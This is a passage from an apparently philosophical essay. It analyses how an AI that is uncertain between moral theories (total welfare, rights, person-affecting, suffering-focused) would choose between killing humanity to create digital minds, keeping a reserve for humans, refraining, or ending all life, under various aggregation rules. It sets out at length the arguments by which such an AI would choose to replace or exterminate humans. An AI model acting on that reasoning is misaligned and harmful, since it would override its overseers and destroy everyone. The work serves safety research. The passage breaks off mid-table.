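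The AI might also be unsure which multiplier is correct. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, discusses "amplifications", theories that give the same verdicts as an existing theory for the same reasons but say that everything matters more. He argues that we can't know that every extreme amplification is false, because the usual tests of a moral theory, such as simplicity and the plausibility of its verdicts, don't distinguish an amplification from the original. If the AI has one-in-a-million credence in a version of the total welfare view on which everything matters a trillion times as much, that version alone is enough to make it choose Replace. An equally likely amplification of the rights view would save humans again, so the result could depend on small differences between near-zero credences.

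### A tiny fraction of an enormous number

A multiplier of 1,175 may sound too large to worry about, and a smaller reserve would raise it. If Reserve set aside only Bostrom's one part in a hundred billion, the AI would not choose Replace until the total welfare view's multiplier reached about 118 billion. Shulman and Bostrom use fractions like these to compare ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds. From a total utilitarian perspective, giving humans 0.01 percent is about 99.99 percent as good as giving them nothing. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be more than 90 percent as good as giving them everything, since digital minds would create so much wealth. They recommend the compromise partly as a hedge against moral error.

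They also recognize that the hedge depends on the decision rule. Under some ways of handling uncertainty about population ethics, the best choice would be to spend everything on digital minds, even for someone who thinks this is unlikely to be the best use of the resources. They find it more plausible that humans should get a share even if giving them nothing would probably be better.

Häggström thinks fractions are the wrong measure. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and deciding whether to set aside the Milky Way as a preserve. The decision affects only what happens in the Milky Way, so the bliss in a hundred billion other galaxies is irrelevant to whether it is right. As a preserve, the galaxy might hold 10²⁴ beings who thrive for trillions of years, when it might otherwise hold 10⁴⁵ even happier beings for about as long. If hedonistic utilitarianism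 is true, choosing the preserve would be worse than every other immoral act on our planet "by many many orders of magnitude". He adds that nobody would excuse a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people were still alive. Even so, he says he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do in that position.

Häggström's figures are only illustrative, but they show what happens when the AI counts lives instead of fractions. Suppose it considers only the total welfare view, at 40 percent, and the rights view, at 30 percent. Keeping the Milky Way for humans costs about 10⁴⁵ happy lives on the total welfare view, because subtracting the 10²⁴ in the preserve makes almost no difference. Replace involves killing 8 billion people. If one killing is as bad on the rights view as the loss of w happy lives is on the total welfare view, Reserve wins only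 if

0.3 × 8 × 10⁹ × w > 0.4 × 10⁴⁵

So w must be greater than about 1.7 × 10³⁵, which is 17 followed by 34 zeros.

A smaller reserve is easier to justify, but not by enough. The galaxy contains at least a hundred billion stars, so a single solar system might provide about one hundred-billionth of its capacity, or 10³⁴ lives. For the AI to leave us that much, each killing would still have to count for about 1.7 × 10²⁴ lives.

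Few people who believe in rights would put the figure nearly that high. MacAskill and Ord consider a theory that allows killing one person to save at least ten thousand others. It is natural to take such a theory as treating a killing as about as bad as saving ten thousand lives is good. If creating a happy life counts for as much as saving one, the AI could then give up at most 60 trillion future lives to avoid killing everyone. That is about six parts in 10²¹ of what the solar system could support. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, a far larger share, so the AI couldn't justify leaving us even our own planet.

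Changing the credences makes little difference. If the AI's credence in the total welfare view fell to 1 percent and its credence in the rights view rose to 69 percent, each killing would still have to count for about 1.8 × 10³³ lives to justify preserving the galaxy. Adding the person-affecting view makes little difference either. If an existing person's life counts for as much on this view as on the total welfare view, a 20 percent credence in it adds the equivalent of 1.6 billion lives in favor of Reserve, against 4 × 10⁴⁴ in favor of Replace.

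### Why larger populations favor the total view

The result doesn't depend on Häggström's figures. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that something similar happens whenever enough possible people are at stake. They consider an agent who is unsure how to value outcomes with different populations and ranks them by their average value across theories, weighted by credence. The theories include the total view, the average view, several person-affecting views, and views on which each additional life adds less value than the last, up to a limit.

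In one case, people alive today can sacrifice some well-being to establish settlements on other planets. On the total view, the benefit grows in proportion to the number of settlements. On a person-affecting view, only the sacrifice counts, and it is the same size however many settlements follow. The other views may also oppose the project, but their opposition has an upper limit.

Let c be the agent's credence in the total view, D(n) the net benefit of n settlements on that view, and B the most that all the other theories can count against the project, after weighting by credence. Settling has the higher expected value whenever

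c × D(n) > B

If c is greater than zero, the inequality will always hold once there are enough settlements, because D(n) grows without limit and B doesn't. A different exchange rate between theories changes how many settlements it takes, but it can't prevent the result unless the rate itself changes with population size.

A theory can avoid being overpowered in this way only if its opposition also grows without limit. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious theory of population ethics meets this condition, with the partial exception of critical-level theories. On these theories, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's well-being is above a certain level, α. An agent with 40 percent credence in the total view and 10 percent in a critical-level theory ranks outcomes as if it had 50 percent credence in a single theory with a critical level of α/5. The agent would therefore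 count creating lives below α/5 as making the world worse, though digital minds built for happiness would probably be well above that level.

The suffering-focused view, which isn't on Greaves and Ord's list, also meets the condition. On this view, Replace gets worse with every new mind, because each adds some expected suffering. If each additional digital mind were more than four times as bad on this view as it is good on the total welfare view, a 10 percent credence in the first would outweigh a 40 percent credence in the second. The AI would then leave the rest of the universe empty. Its choice between Refrain and End life would depend on what happens on Earth, and 8 billion killings could affect that choice because the enormous number of potential digital minds would no longer outweigh them.

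Greaves and Ord also set aside theories on which some outcomes can't be compared or on which rankings run in a circle. They consider only how good outcomes are, not what an agent may do, so their result doesn't directly cover the rights view. Their reasoning still applies to that view if killing is only finitely wrong, because eight billion killings are equally wrong whether the AI replaces the victims with a trillion digital minds or with 10⁴⁵.

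The inequality shows only that some population is large enough, so they also estimate whether real populations would be. They assume that the total view and a person-affecting view agree about the value of benefits to existing people. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. Suppose also that people alive today could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being. The total view then favors the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the person-affecting view opposes it. For space settlement, they assume 100,000 new planets, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The ratio is then a hundred million to one. Such results are much harder to get with methods that give each theory equal influence, such as normalization.

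In both examples, the total view favors keeping humanity alive because our descendants would fill the future. An AI that could fill the future with digital minds doesn't have this reason to keep us. Once something else can produce more well-being from the same resources, the argument for making sacrifices to prevent human extinction becomes an argument for causing it.

### Should this count against the rule?

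Greaves and Ord accept that one could reasonably reject the rule because of their results. A tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is wonderful shouldn't lead someone to do it if they are more than 99.9999 percent sure that it is terrible. Bostrom's example of Pascal's Mugging raises the same problem for uncertainty about facts. An unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that he is telling the truth makes the deal look worthwhile. But people are right to insure their homes against unlikely fires, so Greaves and Ord would rather modify the rule for extreme cases than abandon it.

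They think their own cases are more like insurance, for two reasons. An honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in the total view or something close to it, and the actions that view recommends in these cases aren't repugnant and at most go against mild preferences. Only the first reason applies to Replace. An AI with 40 percent credence in the total welfare view isn't acting on a remote possibility, but it would kill everyone on the basis of a theory it thinks is probably false.

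*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain, such as trillions of blissful lives, can be better than saving one life for certain. But the argument is about uncertain outcomes, and someone could accept it while denying that moral theories should be averaged in the same way.

MacAskill and Ord point out that the problem isn't unique to moral uncertainty. Expected value theory has the same difficulty with uncertainty about facts, so they suggest using whatever solution turns out to work there. One possible solution is a ceiling on value. If the value of happy minds leveled off as their number grew, a hundred billion galaxies could provide nearly all the value possible, and one more would add almost nothing. Bostrom's reasoning in fractions would then be sound, and the AI could leave us the Milky Way and lose very little value.

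A ceiling also has odd consequences. MacAskill and Ord note that it would make the value of a choice depend on the past. If vast numbers of happy beings had already lived in some distant part of the universe, an AI that accepted the ceiling would have less reason to help anyone now.

Baker argues that a ceiling wouldn't solve the problem, because a morally uncertain agent can't just decide that value has one. It should have some credence in theories without a ceiling, and those theories will dominate the sum. Suppose the AI has 30 percent credence in the rights view and only a thousandth of a percent in the total welfare view without a ceiling. Each killing would still have to count for about 4 × 10³⁰ lives to justify preserving the galaxy. Baker also thinks the version without a ceiling is quite plausible. He cites the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that we can always imagine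 more orphans who need help, and that each of them matters just as much as those already counted.

The AI's builders would therefore need to do more than persuade it that value probably has a ceiling. Baker finds problems with three other remedies: risk aversion, normalization, and ignoring any theory the agent knows to be false. He thinks the last wouldn't exclude the total welfare view, for instance, because we don't know that view is false.

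### Infinite stakes on both sides

So far, this section has treated the wrongness of killing as finite. But some theories prohibit certain acts whatever the consequences, and the most natural way to include them in the sum is to score those acts at minus infinity. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in an absolute ban on lying. Since 1 percent of minus infinity is still minus infinity, under this rule he should not lie.

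An absolute ban on killing would protect humanity in the same way. Replace and End life would each total minus infinity, while Reserve and Refrain would keep finite scores. It wouldn't matter how many digital minds the AI could create, or whether its credence in the ban was 30 percent or one in a trillion.

The AI couldn't reasonably avoid this by giving the ban zero credence. MacAskill and Ord point out that, on the usual understanding of credence, zero means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind. But if everyone came to accept absolute bans after long reflection, that would surely be some evidence for them.

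Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to a theory on which ending all suffering is infinitely important. If the AI had any credence in that theory, however small, and none in the absolute ban on killing, End life would have an infinite expected score, and the AI would painlessly kill everyone.

If the AI takes both theories seriously, End life has some chance of being infinitely good and some chance of being infinitely bad. Its expected choiceworthiness is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so the rule can't rank End life against Refrain. The AI could instead treat failing to end suffering as infinitely bad, but then all four options would get minus infinity and tie. MacAskill and Ord write that the problem of conflicting infinities "simply breaks" the rule. They think real agents face it in every choice, because any option is infinitely right on some theory and infinitely wrong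 on another.

Baker considers two repairs. One is to choose the option for which the chance of an infinitely good result minus the chance of an infinitely bad one is highest. If the AI had 2 percent credence in the absolute ban on killing and 1 percent in the infinite duty to end suffering, it would reject End life. If those credences were swapped, it would choose End life. The other 97 percent of its credence, in theories with finite stakes, would only break ties between the infinite theories' verdicts. Baker finds this intolerable because an agent following this rule would accept enormous, near-certain suffering for a slightly better chance at an infinite good.

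The other repair uses surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities that can be added and subtracted much like ordinary numbers. An infinite quantity minus itself is zero, and half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole. This makes the sums well defined, but any ordinary fraction of an infinite quantity still exceeds every finite number, so theories with infinite stakes still determine every decision.

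MacAskill and Ord suggest that absolute bans might only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another, in which case the AI could combine them with other theories by voting. They also describe a different way to compare an absolute ban with utilitarianism. In Doug's case, we could assume that the two theories agree about how bad a lie is, instead of how good it is to save a life. Saving a life would then have only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory, and lying would no longer be infinitely bad compared with what matters to a utilitarian. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less intuitive than the usual one, but they aren't certain it is wrong, so they suggest that Doug divide his credence between the two. He should then lie if he has at least one ninety-ninth as much credence in utilitarianism with the new comparison as he has in the ban.

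Their suggestion gives a sensible answer for Doug, but it would remove humanity's protection. Suppose the AI is unsure how to compare the total welfare view with the absolute ban, and has some credence that they agree about how bad it is to kill one person. On that comparison, the 8 billion killings are not infinitely worse than losing 10⁴⁵ happy lives. The AI would choose Replace if its credence in the total welfare view, compared in this way, were even 10⁻³⁵ times its credence in the ban.

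## Can capping each theory's influence stop the swamping?

When the AI counts lives, it chooses Replace because nothing limits how much can be at stake on the total welfare view. One remedy is normalization, in which the AI rescales every theory's scores before averaging them so that no theory gains influence merely by using larger numbers.

The example's table already uses range normalization, which Lockhart proposed, so the options keep their earlier order: Reserve, Refrain, Replace, End life. For each theory, the AI subtracts the lowest score from every score, then divides the results by the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so that every theory's scores run from 0 to 1. If someone multiplied the total welfare scores by a million, the normalized scores would be the same, and the AI would still choose Reserve.

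The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objects that this is arbitrary. The AI could just as well equalize the distance between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues agree, and argue for equalizing the variance instead, which measures how widely a theory's scores are spread. The AI finds the mean of a theory's scores, squares each score's distance from the mean, and averages the squares. The square root of that average is the standard deviation. The new score is

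z(A) = (CW(A) − mean) ÷ standard deviation

On the total welfare view, the mean is 0.502 and the standard deviation 0.497, so Replace gets about 1.00. The whole table becomes:

| Theory | Replace | Reserve | Refrain | End life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare view | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| Rights view | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.10 | −1.00 |
| Person-affecting view | −0.99 | 1.21 | 0.77 | −0.99 |
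| Suffering-focused view | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Average, weighted by credence | −0.20 | 0.81 | 0.18 | −0.79 |

The order is the same as before. Each theory happens to put two options near the top of its range and two near the bottom, so the four standard deviations are almost equal and the new scaling changes little.

The choice of method matters more when theories distribute value differently across acts. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 1 percent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a version of utilitarianism with limits on value. On that version, the best possible act saves 10 billion lives and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. If she equalizes the ranges across all possible choices, one lie counts as much as the difference between those two acts. She then mustn't lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her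 credence in the ban were 0.000001 percent. Variance normalization gives the ban much less weight, because a theory that puts nearly every act at one extreme or the other has a high variance relative to its range.

The fault in range normalization could help humanity. A rights view that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden has the same structure as the ban on lying, so it would get the same boost.

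### What "equal say" means

The case for variance rests on the idea that theories with equal credence should have equal say, which MacAskill and colleagues make precise in two ways. One starts from a theory that gives every option the same score and so can never affect a decision. With four options, a theory's scores are the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, and the theories that score all four equally lie on a line. The farther a theory is from that line, the more it can influence the choice. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so giving theories equal say means giving them equal variance.

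The other way uses the idea of voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet how the agent will divide its credence among the theories. A tiny increase in its credence in a theory should then improve the expected result by that theory's own standards, and the improvement should be the same size for every theory. If the agent measures the improvement on the same scale it uses to choose, only variance normalization achieves this.

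These arguments are less decisive than they sound. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that slightly different assumptions about distance support range normalization, or a method based on the average distance from the median score. Different assumptions about voting power support equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. The three tentatively favor variance because it is the only method that both approaches can support. A researcher who worked on the problem with them writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they found no clearly best method.

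Variance also depends on how the AI counts its options. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that each have a variance of 54 over four options. If the agent counts one option as two morally equivalent versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the theories no longer have equal influence. They solve this by giving each option a size, which is divided when the option is split. But whoever programs the AI must then decide how large a share of the possibilities "leave humans alone" takes up.

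### This choice, or every choice?

So far, the AI has rescaled each theory using only the options in front of it, which philosophers call narrow normalization. This method can make a trivial loss look enormous. Suppose the AI has 60 percent credence in the total welfare view and divides the rest among the other three theories in the same proportions as before. With all four options available, it chooses Reserve. If only Replace and Reserve are available, rescaling stretches the 0.001 gap between them on the total welfare view to fill the whole range. Setting aside a thousandth of the universe for humans then counts as much against Reserve on that view as killing everyone counts against Replace on the rights view, and the AI chooses Replace by 60 percent to 40.

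In any choice between two options, narrow normalization favors the one backed by more total credence. Ursula, who traded in a circle and ended up with something worse than she started with, would make the same trades under this rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method can produce such circles.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer broad normalization. The AI averages a theory's range or variance across all the sets of options it might face, weighting each set by its probability, and uses that average to rescale the theory once and for all. MacAskill and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, tentatively prefer the narrow method, partly because it is easier to use. An agent can roughly list the options in front of it but can hardly know how they compare with every conceivable option.

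Broad normalization allows one choice to matter more than another on the same theory, as seems right. But the total welfare view could still dominate the choice of humanity's fate, because that choice could matter far more than most on this view. Suppose it matters a billion times as much as the average choice on the total welfare and suffering-focused views, because it settles what happens to a hundred billion galaxies, but only a thousand times as much on the other two views. Broad range normalization then makes the first two theories' ranges a million times as long as the others'. Choosing Replace over Reserve gains a net 300 points on those two theories and loses less than half a point on the others, so the AI kills everyone. Although the total welfare view has equal influence over the AI's choices as a whole, nearly all of that influence falls on this one.

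This has a limit, because the average includes the choice itself. If the AI gave choices like this one a probability of one in a thousand, none of them could be more than a thousand times as important as the average on any theory. By the table's scores, that isn't quite enough for Replace to win. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the agent's fundamental prior probabilities, those it would have before learning anything about its situation, and a choice about the whole accessible universe would presumably have a prior probability far below one in a thousand.

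### Dropping the extreme scores

The AI could instead ignore the most extreme scores and leave the rest unchanged. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the swamping with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in the right room, and there is a 50 percent chance that the four people who live in the left room are still inside. It has 99 percent credence in utilitarianism, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1 percent in a theory of duties, which scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot enters the right room because of a theory in which it has only 1 percent credence.

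Under their trimmed-mean rule, the programmer picks a number k, at least zero and below 0.5. For each option, the robot ranks the theories from lowest score to highest. It removes theories from the bottom as long as their combined credence is at most k, does the same from the top, and adds up the remaining scores, weighted by credence. With k at 0.1, the theory of duties drops out for both rooms and the robot goes left. If k is zero, nothing drops out and the rule is ordinary expected choiceworthiness. As k approaches 0.5, only the middle of the ranking is left, and the robot chooses the option with the highest median score.

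Szabo and colleagues call a rule fanatical at level k if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, someone could add theories with a combined credence of k or less that would dictate the ranking. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low. The trimmed mean is fanatical at every level above its own k, but not at k or below. The median rule isn't fanatical at any level below one half, but a theory with more than half the credence always determines its ranking, however much is at stake according to the other theories.

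With the example's scores, Reserve wins for every permitted value of k. When k is 0.1, only End life's expected value changes noticeably, falling from 0.100 to zero because the AI drops the one theory that favors it.

Multiplying the total welfare scores by a million is a harder test, because normalization then no longer protects anyone. Trimming with k at 0.1 doesn't protect humans either, because the total welfare view has 40 percent credence and stays in the sum. Replace wins until k reaches 0.4, when it scores zero, Reserve scores 0.2 and Refrain scores 0.3, so the AI leaves everything alone. Refrain beats Reserve only because the theory left in its sum has more credence, since both theories give their option a full score of 1. Trimming was designed for theories with very low credence, like the robot's 1 percent theory of duties. To stop the total welfare view from swamping the others,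 the AI would have to ignore a theory it thinks has a 40 percent chance of being true.

### Baker's case against the standard replies

Baker thinks normalization is a bad way to stop swamping because it hides differences in stakes that ought to matter. He imagines an agent with equal credence in Singer's demanding view about helping the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on *The Big Lebowski* that mainly teaches people to take it easy. Surely the agent should put much more effort into helping people than into bowling, but normalization gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view.

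MacAskill and colleagues have a partial answer, since they propose normalization only for theories whose units can't be compared. If there is no fact about which theory has more at stake, normalization can't hide one. But most people would say that more is at stake on Singer's view, which suggests that the comparison makes sense. The same applies to the AI's case. Anyone who thinks a hundred billion galaxies of bliss obviously matter more than a broken promise already believes that some theories can be compared.

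The other standard reply is to apply whatever solves the same problem for uncertainty about facts. Baker objects to limits on value because the AI should have some credence in theories without limits. This objection doesn't apply to risk aversion, which is a feature of the agent rather than of a moral theory. He considers two versions of risk aversion. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's, a cautious agent shrinks the probability of a good result, for instance by squaring it, so that 0.5 counts as 0.25. A theory can still dominate, but the stakes must be higher. In the other, the agent rounds small probabilities down to zero, which causes other problems. For example, it would treat a gamble that almost certainly wins a penny but has a tiny chance of doom as simply a penny.

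In the other version, the agent limits how much it cares about choiceworthiness, whichever theory supplies the score. Baker's example is a function that stays close to the original score when the score is small but never exceeds 100. Suppose an agent has 99.999 percent credence in a moderate theory that scores act A at 10 and act B at 5, and 0.001 percent credence in a fanatical theory that scores A at 5 and B at 1,000,000. Without the limit, the expected choiceworthiness is about 10 for A and 15 for B, so the agent chooses B. With the limit, B's value falls to about 5 and the agent chooses A.

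Baker calls the cap a plausible response but raises two objections. First, if one theory has 100,000 at stake and another 10,000, both are effectively at the cap, so an agent with 49 percent credence in the first and 51 percent in the second follows the second. Second, an agent who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether a rule this cautious is right. If it gives some weight to the rule without a cap, the enormous numbers affect its decision again through that rule. Defenders of the cap could answer that an agent should follow the correct decision theory whatever it believes about decision theory, and Baker leaves this open. He concludes that maximizing expected choiceworthiness looks much less plausible when compared with rivals that avoid fanaticism.

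An AI with this kind of limit would probably keep a reserve, for the same reason as an AI that believed value has a ceiling. It would lose almost nothing by giving up a galaxy, while killing everyone would still be terrible on the rights view.

### Taking the numbers from the agent

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, attributes swamping to the fact that maximizing expected choiceworthiness takes its numbers directly from the moral theories, whereas ordinary decision theory uses the agent's desires. He proposes that the agent ask how much it would desire each option if a given theory were true, and then average those desires. Even when supposing that an extreme theory is true, an agent may desire what the theory recommends only to a limited degree, and the rules of rational choice don't require a stronger desire. Because all the desires belong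 to one agent, there is also no need to convert units between theories.

This seems true of many people, who care about morality among other things. It offers much less protection against Bostrom's AI, whose only goal is to do what is right. Makins accepts that swamping returns if moral judgments always override an agent's other motives, and he suggests that anyone who believes they do should perhaps stop regarding swamping as a problem. The builders could give the AI a limited concern for morality, or a separate attachment to humans. But then humanity's safety would depend on how strong those desires were, and the builders would have to choose that strength much as they would have to choose an exchange rate between theories.

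### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Every cap has a drawback. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2021) shows that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three flaws. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

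A series of trades shows how the problem arises. Someone starts with a guaranteed benefit and swaps it for a 99.9 percent chance of a vastly larger one. They keep swapping, each time reducing the chance by a thousandth of its current value and increasing the prize by as much as they like. After ten thousand swaps, the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000, and further swaps can make it arbitrarily small. If every swap is an improvement, and a series of improvements always ends in something better than the starting point, the last gamble is better than the original guarantee, which is reckless. Rejecting some swap, however large the prize, is timid. The only other option is to accept every swap but deny that the last gamble is better than the guarantee.

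The rules for the AI have different flaws. Plain expected choiceworthiness is reckless. So is broad normalization if a theory's scores have no upper limit, because a large enough number of happy minds can still outweigh any difference in credence after the AI has fixed the scale. Narrow normalization is non-transitive, as Ursula's trades show. Limiting how much the agent cares is timid. Trimming is also timid, because with k at 0.1, a theory with 10.1 percent credence can determine the AI's whole choice, while the AI may ignore the same theory at 10 percent.

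Timidity looks like the best of these flaws for humanity, since it would stop the AI from killing everyone on the basis of a theory it thinks very unlikely. But timidity would also make the AI ignore a small chance that killing us is monstrous.

### When the AI can't keep a reserve

Most of the protection so far has come from Reserve, which is only slightly worse than the best option on the total welfare view, so almost any cap favors it. If the AI can't set a region aside, perhaps because the people in it might build a rival AI, only Replace, Refrain and End life remain, and the AI rescales the scores to fit. With the original credences, Refrain then wins under range normalization by 0.594 to 0.400, so humans survive.

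If the AI's credence in the total welfare view rises to 70 percent, with 15 percent in the rights view, 10 in the person-affecting view and 5 in the suffering-focused view, Replace scores 0.700 and Refrain 0.302, so the AI kills everyone. If the other theories keep these relative proportions, the AI switches from Refrain to Replace when its credence in the total welfare view reaches just under half, under both range and variance normalization. The median rule also chooses Replace once that credence exceeds half.

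Even a 40 percent credence in the total welfare view may be enough for Replace to win. When theories share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues rescale them together, because rescaling them separately would erase a comparison the agent can make. The total welfare and person-affecting views could both use the same units of well-being. If the AI puts them on one scale, the lives of 8 billion existing people are negligible beside those of the digital minds, and the person-affecting view loses nearly all its influence. Under range normalization with the original credences, Replace then beats Refrain by 0.400 to 0.394.

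An uncapped rule could save humanity, because even 5 percent credence in an absolute ban on killing would rule out Replace unless another theory had infinite stakes in favor of Replace. Normalization would reduce the ban's influence to its 5 percent share, and trimming with k at 0.1 would remove that influence entirely.

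## How would ranked voting among moral theories decide?

Normalization rescales the gaps between a theory's scores, so it doesn't work on a theory that only ranks the options. The rights view may be such a theory.

A theory's rankings of gambles can sometimes show how much better one option is than another. Suppose a theory ranks saving one person for certain equal to a coin flip between saving two people and saving nobody. Saving two is then twice as good as saving one. But this method requires the theory's rankings of gambles to obey certain axioms, and theories close to common-sense intuition often break them. An AI that took such a theory seriously would have only its ranking of the options to work with.

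Elections have the same limitation, since a ballot that lists candidates in order doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one to the next. MacAskill and colleagues therefore borrow from social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as the study of collective decision procedures. They treat each moral theory as a voter whose vote counts in proportion to the agent's credence in it. One problem with real elections disappears. Voters can lie about their preferences to get a better result, but a moral theory can't, because the agent already knows how it ranks the options. (Delegates who negotiate before voting may have more room for tactics.)

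### Majorities or ranks?

Condorcet methods compare every pair of options by vote. An option that beats each of the others wins.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the appeal of ranked voting with Julia, a judge who is confident that the man on trial is innocent. A crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. Ordering a retrial would lead to an acquittal later, with much less danger of a riot. She has 35 percent credence in a utilitarian theory that ranks convicting first, then a retrial, then acquitting. A common-sense theory, at 34 percent, ranks a retrial first and convicting last. A theory of duties, at 31 percent, ranks acquitting first and convicting last. Under both My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option, she should convict, though she is 65 percent sure that this is the worst option. In pairwise votes, a retrial beats convicting by 65 to 35 and acquitting by 69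 to 31.

Often no option beats all the others, as with the three options that Ursula traded in a circle. A Condorcet method then needs a further rule. The Simpson–Kramer method, for example, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest.

MacAskill and colleagues reject Condorcet methods because of how they respond to new evidence. In their example, Jane, a military commander, has to get aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go in moderately armed (C) or go in heavily armed (D). After hearing new arguments, she becomes more confident in the strictest theory about killing, and her credences in the others shrink in proportion.

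| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Partial to her own side | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mildly against killing as a means | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderately against it | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Strictly against it | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

At first, D's worst defeat is to C, by 4/16. Every other option has a worse defeat, so the Simpson–Kramer method picks D. Afterward, D loses to C by 8/20, while B never loses by more than 2/20, so the method picks B. Jane has switched from D to B because she became more confident in a theory that ranks D above B. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method can produce this kind of reversal.

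An AI would have a bad trait if good arguments for the rights view could lead it to choose an option that view ranks lower.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the Borda rule. Under each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In Jane's case, the new arguments move the choice from A, which the strictest theory ranks last, to D, which it ranks second.

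The Borda rule can pass over an option that wins every pairwise vote. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to a tennis tournament in which one player wins every match on a tiebreak, while another loses narrowly to that player and easily beats everyone else. A Condorcet method makes the first player champion. The Borda rule adds up the margins, so it favors the second. MacAskill and colleagues think each answer has some merit.

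They argue formally that, among the plausible voting systems people commonly discuss, only scoring rules respond properly to changes in credence. A scoring rule gives each option points for its position in each ranking. My Favorite Option is a scoring rule that gives points only for first place. The Borda rule is the only scoring rule that also satisfies a condition they call Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if, for every pair of options, the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one.

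### How the four theories would vote

The AI's four theories give the following Borda scores. The rights view and the person-affecting view each rank Replace and End life tied for last, so both options get −2.

| Theory | Credence | Replace | Reserve | Refrain | End life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare view | 40% | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Rights view | 30% | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Person-affecting view | 20% | −2 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
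| Suffering-focused view | 10% | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total, weighted by credence | | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.9 |

Reserve wins because theories with a combined credence of 90 percent rank it first or second. It is also the Condorcet winner, beating Replace and Refrain by 60 to 40 each and End life by 90 to 10. So the AI would keep a region for humans under either method, without needing to know how large the gaps between options are.

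The two methods can give different results if the AI becomes more confident in the total welfare view. Once its credence in that view passes 50 percent, Replace wins every pairwise vote, and the AI kills everyone if it uses a Condorcet method. Under the Borda rule, if the other theories keep their relative proportions, Reserve wins until credence in the total welfare view reaches about 64 percent.

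But the Borda rule also ignores that the total welfare view puts Reserve only a thousandth of a point below Replace, which is why Reserve is such a good compromise. Suppose the AI has credence only in the total welfare view and the rights view, and End life isn't available. The total welfare view ranks the options Replace, Reserve, Refrain, and the rights view ranks them in reverse. At 50 percent credence in each, all three options score zero, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer keeping a reserve to killing everyone. At 51 percent for the total welfare view, Replace wins. An AI that maximized expected choiceworthiness with the table's scores would still keep the reserve.

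MacAskill and colleagues anticipate the objection that a middle option should win when two theories are directly opposed. They answer that this preference is a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent who is neutral about risk when it can average scores should also be neutral when it can only count ranks. This is reasonable for two theories that only rank options. But the total welfare view also measures the gaps between options, and MacAskill and colleagues don't think an agent should ignore them. They apply the Borda rule only to theories that lack this information, then rescale the resulting scores to the same variance as the other theories' scores and average them all.

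If only the rights view lacks gaps, and the AI rescales each of the other theories separately, this mixed method gives Reserve about 0.68 and Refrain 0.27. Replace and End life score below zero. Reserve again benefits from being nearly the best option on the total welfare view.

### Adding a crueler way to replace humanity

Suppose the AI can't keep a reserve and has ruled out ending all life, so it must choose between Replace and Refrain. With two options, the Borda rule is a majority vote weighted by credence, so Refrain wins by 60 to 40. Replace would win if credence in the total welfare view rose above 50 percent.

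Then the AI notices that it could also replace humanity painfully. Every theory ranks this crueler plan below the painless one. The total welfare view still ranks it above Refrain, because the suffering of 8 billion people as they die is tiny compared with the bliss of the digital minds that follow. The scores are now:

| Theories | Credence | Replace gently | Replace cruelly | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
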